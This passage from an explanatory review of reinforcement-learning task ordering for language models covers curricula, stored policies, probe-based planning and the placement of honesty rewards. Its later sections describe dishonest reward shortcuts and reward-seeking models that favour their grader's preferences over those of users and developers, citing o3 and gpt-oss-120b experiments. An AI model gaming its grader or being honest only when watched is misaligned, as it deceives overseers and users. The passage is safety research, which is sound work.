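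Zhang and colleagues tested CARE-RL in only one order, but they compared two orders for the plain sequence. On Qwen3-4B, the overall score was 48.3 whether chat or mathematics came last, but each of the two scored higher when it came last. Chat scored 44.9 rather than 42.1, and mathematics scored 62.3 rather than 60.3.

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 41.1 on chat when chat training came after mathematics and 38.3 when it came before. Cai and colleagues had found the opposite with the same base model. Zhang and colleagues started with a stage of instruction following, trained for one epoch per domain instead of two, and adjusted small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. They also used different chat tests. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so the order that works better in one recipe may not suit another.

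### Starting with easy problems

Within a single domain, an obvious order is from easy to hard. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, argue for it because a model that almost never solves hard problems gets almost no reward from them. They found that easy tasks were important at first but had to be faded out to prevent overfitting. They also prove that, if a hard task can be suitably divided into easier ones, learning in stages needs fewer samples in total than learning the hard task directly.

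Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found that the order of training problems made almost no difference. They used artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty depends on the number of reasoning steps, quantities or characters. They compared five schedules, including easy to hard, hard to easy and random sampling, on models from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. Every schedule had the same number of updates, and the tests included harder problems than any in training.

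For example, Llama3.2-1B was trained on arithmetic problems with one to five steps. Its accuracy on six-step problems rose from 16% to 87% with random sampling and to 86% with an easy-to-hard schedule. On problems with 11 or more steps, it reached 27% with random sampling and 28% with the schedule. Supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given that they compare schedules with different baselines. Random sampling in Mordig and colleagues' experiments included easy problems throughout, so the model could learn from them in any order. Parashar and colleagues' proof compares a staged schedule with training directly on the hard task. Easy problems can therefore be necessary even if it doesn't matter whether they come first.

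The models in Mordig and colleagues' experiments could also earn some reward on the harder training problems from the start. On another kind of arithmetic problem, the Llama model initially solved 4% of the hardest training examples. At that rate, about 28% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer. If the success rate were 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups would, and random sampling would waste nearly all its attempts at hard problems. An easy-to-hard schedule should help most when success is that rare. Mordig and colleagues also leave open the possibility that such a schedule speeds up learning without changing the final score.

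Nguyen and colleagues found that training only on easy problems reduced coverage, which independently supports fading out easy problems. Fading them out also saves computation, because a problem the model always solves provides no training signal under GRPO.

The order of tasks may matter less within one kind of problem than between domains, because easy and hard versions of a problem call for the same skill. A model that moves from three-step to five-step arithmetic extends what it already does, but moving from multiple-choice science to logic puzzles may require it to change how it answers.

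### Keeping several past policies

All these schedules keep training a single model. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) instead store a collection of past policies and choose the best starting point from it for each new task. They tested this on small agents that learned five grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and opening a door, and then encountered them again.

After each task, the TeLAPA method makes many slightly altered copies of the trained policy and keeps about 256 that still perform well but behave differently from one another. When a new task arrives, it picks a varied set of candidates from the policies stored after all earlier tasks and trains each briefly on the new task with a fresh optimiser. It then chooses the candidate that improves most readily among those with nearly the best results.

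The average success rate was 0.71 with TeLAPA and 0.59 for one continually trained policy, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Storing one policy per task and reusing it only when the same task returned gave 0.53. In 35.5% of the task pairs, the policy that was best on the old task did worse on the new one after brief training than another competent policy from the same collection.

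Agents trained from scratch on each task averaged 0.37, so even the continually trained policy benefited from its earlier training overall. TeLAPA's advantage therefore supports choosing a good starting point more than it supports repairing damage. TeLAPA took 1.3 times as long to run as continual training.

A collection this large is less practical for language models, since 256 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Keeping a few checkpoints takes far less storage, and a developer can use them as teachers as well as starting points. One method that Zhang and colleagues compared with CARE-RL trains the current model to match the output probabilities of the best checkpoint for each domain. On Qwen3-4B, this method reached an overall score of 49.8, compared with 48.3 for the plain sequence and 50.7 for CARE-RL.

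### A planning example with short probes

Brief training tests like TeLAPA's might help developers choose a task order before committing to a full run. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model to eventually learn scheduling puzzles and must decide whether to train it on algebra or science first. Each stage would normally last 2,000 updates.

Every 500 updates, the developer copies the model, clears the optimiser's averages and trains the copy on scheduling for 50 updates. The developer then tests the copy on 1,000 unseen puzzles and discards it. The developer repeats each probe three times and averages the results. The fresh-start baseline is 32%, the base model's score after the same 50 updates.

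| Updates in first stage | Algebra score | Scheduling probe after algebra | Science score | Scheduling probe after science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 32% | 35% | 32% |
| 500 | 55% | 37% | 48% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 38% | 54% | 31% |
| 1,500 | 67% | 36% | 57% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 33% | not run | not run |

The developer fixes these rules in advance:

1. Continue if the first task has gained more points since the last checkpoint than the probe has lost.
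2. Otherwise, stop and go back to the previous checkpoint.
3. If the probe is more than 3 points below the baseline, run a longer one. If the gap closes, allow more time for the later task. If it doesn't, restore the last checkpoint within the margin and mix in the later task.

The third rule takes priority over the others. Its 3-point margin is about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. The first rule gives equal weight to a point in algebra and a point in scheduling, which the developer should change if one task matters more.

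Between 1,500 and 2,000 updates, the algebra score rises 2 points and the probe score falls 3, so the developer returns to the checkpoint at 1,500. At 2,000 updates the model still beats the baseline, so the probe shows no plasticity loss relative to a fresh start, but the benefit of algebra for scheduling is shrinking.

After 1,500 updates of science training, the model's probe score is 6 points below the baseline. The developer runs a longer probe of 200 updates, in which the base model reaches 45% and the science model 39%. The gap has not closed, so the developer restores the science checkpoint from update 1,000 and trains it for another 500 updates with 10% scheduling prompts.

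The next probe gives 37%, 5 points above the baseline. However, the model has now had 100 updates' worth of scheduling, 50 during the mixed stage and 50 in the probe, so it should be compared with the base model after the same amount of scheduling, which scores 39%. Mixing has brought the gap within the margin, but science still gives the model no advantage, so the developer chooses algebra.

The compute needed for this comparison depends mostly on how many candidates the developer tries. A plain run of algebra and then scheduling takes 4,000 updates. Probing the base model and the four algebra checkpoints adds 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 updates, or 19%. The science branch adds 2,000 updates of training and 1,300 of probes, which brings the total to roughly double the plain run. Dropping science at 1,000 updates, when its probe was already 7 points behind algebra's, would have cut that branch from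 3,300 updates to 1,300. If the stages were ten times as long and the probes stayed the same, the 750 probe updates for algebra would add less than 2%.

A first check requires no training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how much rewards vary within groups of answers at the starting checkpoint to forecast how fast reward will rise. With one constant fitted on a single run, the forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. If two checkpoints had the same average score on the scheduling puzzles, this method would predict faster gains for the one that solves many of them occasionally than for the one that solves a few every time.

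This check can detect a weak reward signal, but not whether the model can still learn well from a strong one. If a checkpoint has varied rewards but learns more slowly in the probe than forecast, its weights are a more likely cause than the reward signal.

Short probes can mislead too. In experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, science training immediately raised a mathematics score but hurt later mathematics training. Before a very expensive run, it would be worth training both the chosen checkpoint and the base model on the later task at full length, perhaps at a smaller scale.

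### Placing rewards for honesty and accepting correction

The order of tasks also matters for rewards meant to make a model honest, obedient to instructions or willing to accept correction. If these rewards come first, later training may overwrite their effects. Instruction following gradually declined in Zhang and colleagues' plain sequence, which is a mild example of this.

Placing a task early might still have a lasting benefit by changing which behaviours the model tries in later stages. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, strategies that are already common before reinforcement learning tend to grow faster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly uses a misbehaviour's initial frequency and the extra reward it earns to predict whether it will grow or shrink under different reward functions.

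A simple calculation suggests that this protection is limited. Suppose a dishonest shortcut earns extra reward, and each update raises the natural logarithm of its odds by 0.1. If the model initially uses the shortcut 1% of the time, it will use it half the time after about 46 updates. If early honesty training has cut the starting rate to 0.01%, this takes about 92 updates, so making the shortcut a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay. In practice the delay could be much longer, because a model that almost never samples the shortcut is rarely rewarded for it. But fixing the reward that favours the shortcut would be more reliable.

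If honesty rewards come last, no later task can overwrite what the model learns from them, but the model may have become harder to change by then. When Cai and colleagues put instruction following last, its final score depended heavily on the order of the two earlier stages. Low variety in the model's responses is a particular risk, because GRPO can't reinforce accepting a correction if the model almost never does it.

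Mixing a rewarded task in throughout training avoids giving it a separate early or late stage. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on the standard mix alone, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53.

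When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give harmful medical answers, the one that had already received the beneficial-trait data kept more of its good behaviour than the baseline. This is some evidence that later training doesn't easily erase the effect of that data, though they say further work is needed to isolate the cause.

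To test placement directly, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks and the same honesty data, with the honesty data at the start, at the end or spread throughout. They would then train all the copies on a further task and measure their honesty again. None of these studies makes that comparison. Jagadeesh and colleagues show that a small share of honesty data is better than none, but they don't show that mixing it in is better than using it first or last.

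### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Mixing many tasks could also encourage the wrong general strategy. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. A reward-seeking model might be honest only where it expects the grader to reward honesty.

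Part of the reason is how many updates can reinforce each habit. In a run of 10,000 updates on one environment, all of them can reinforce a habit that works only there. If the run covers 100 environments equally, only 100 updates can reinforce each local habit, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives a similar result, but there the outcome also depends on how common reward-seeking is at first. The rarer it is, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. In this model, early training that makes reward-seeking rarer would therefore allow a broader mix of tasks later without reward-seeking taking over.

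These are predictions from simplified models, but experiments show that reward-seeking can increase during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one behaviour and its users or developers preferred another, and later versions followed the grader's preference more. In the same project, according to Apollo Research, training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33% to 86%. Neither experiment isolated the effect of variety.

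The prediction is more about the number of different environments than their order. Training on 100 environments one after another covers the same range as mixing them, and a general strategy could still gain from every stage, so avoiding a mix may not prevent the problem. Training on fewer environments might, but the model would also learn fewer skills.

The same pressure could favour good traits. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model is more likely to learn whatever is simple and useful across all of its training, which developers could use to select for better behaviour. If every task penalises false claims about the work, honesty is useful throughout training instead of only in a separate honesty task. However, reward-seeking would still earn just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. To distinguish honesty from reward-seeking,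 a developer could repeat Højmark and colleagues' test on checkpoints from a narrow run and a varied run with the same total number of updates.
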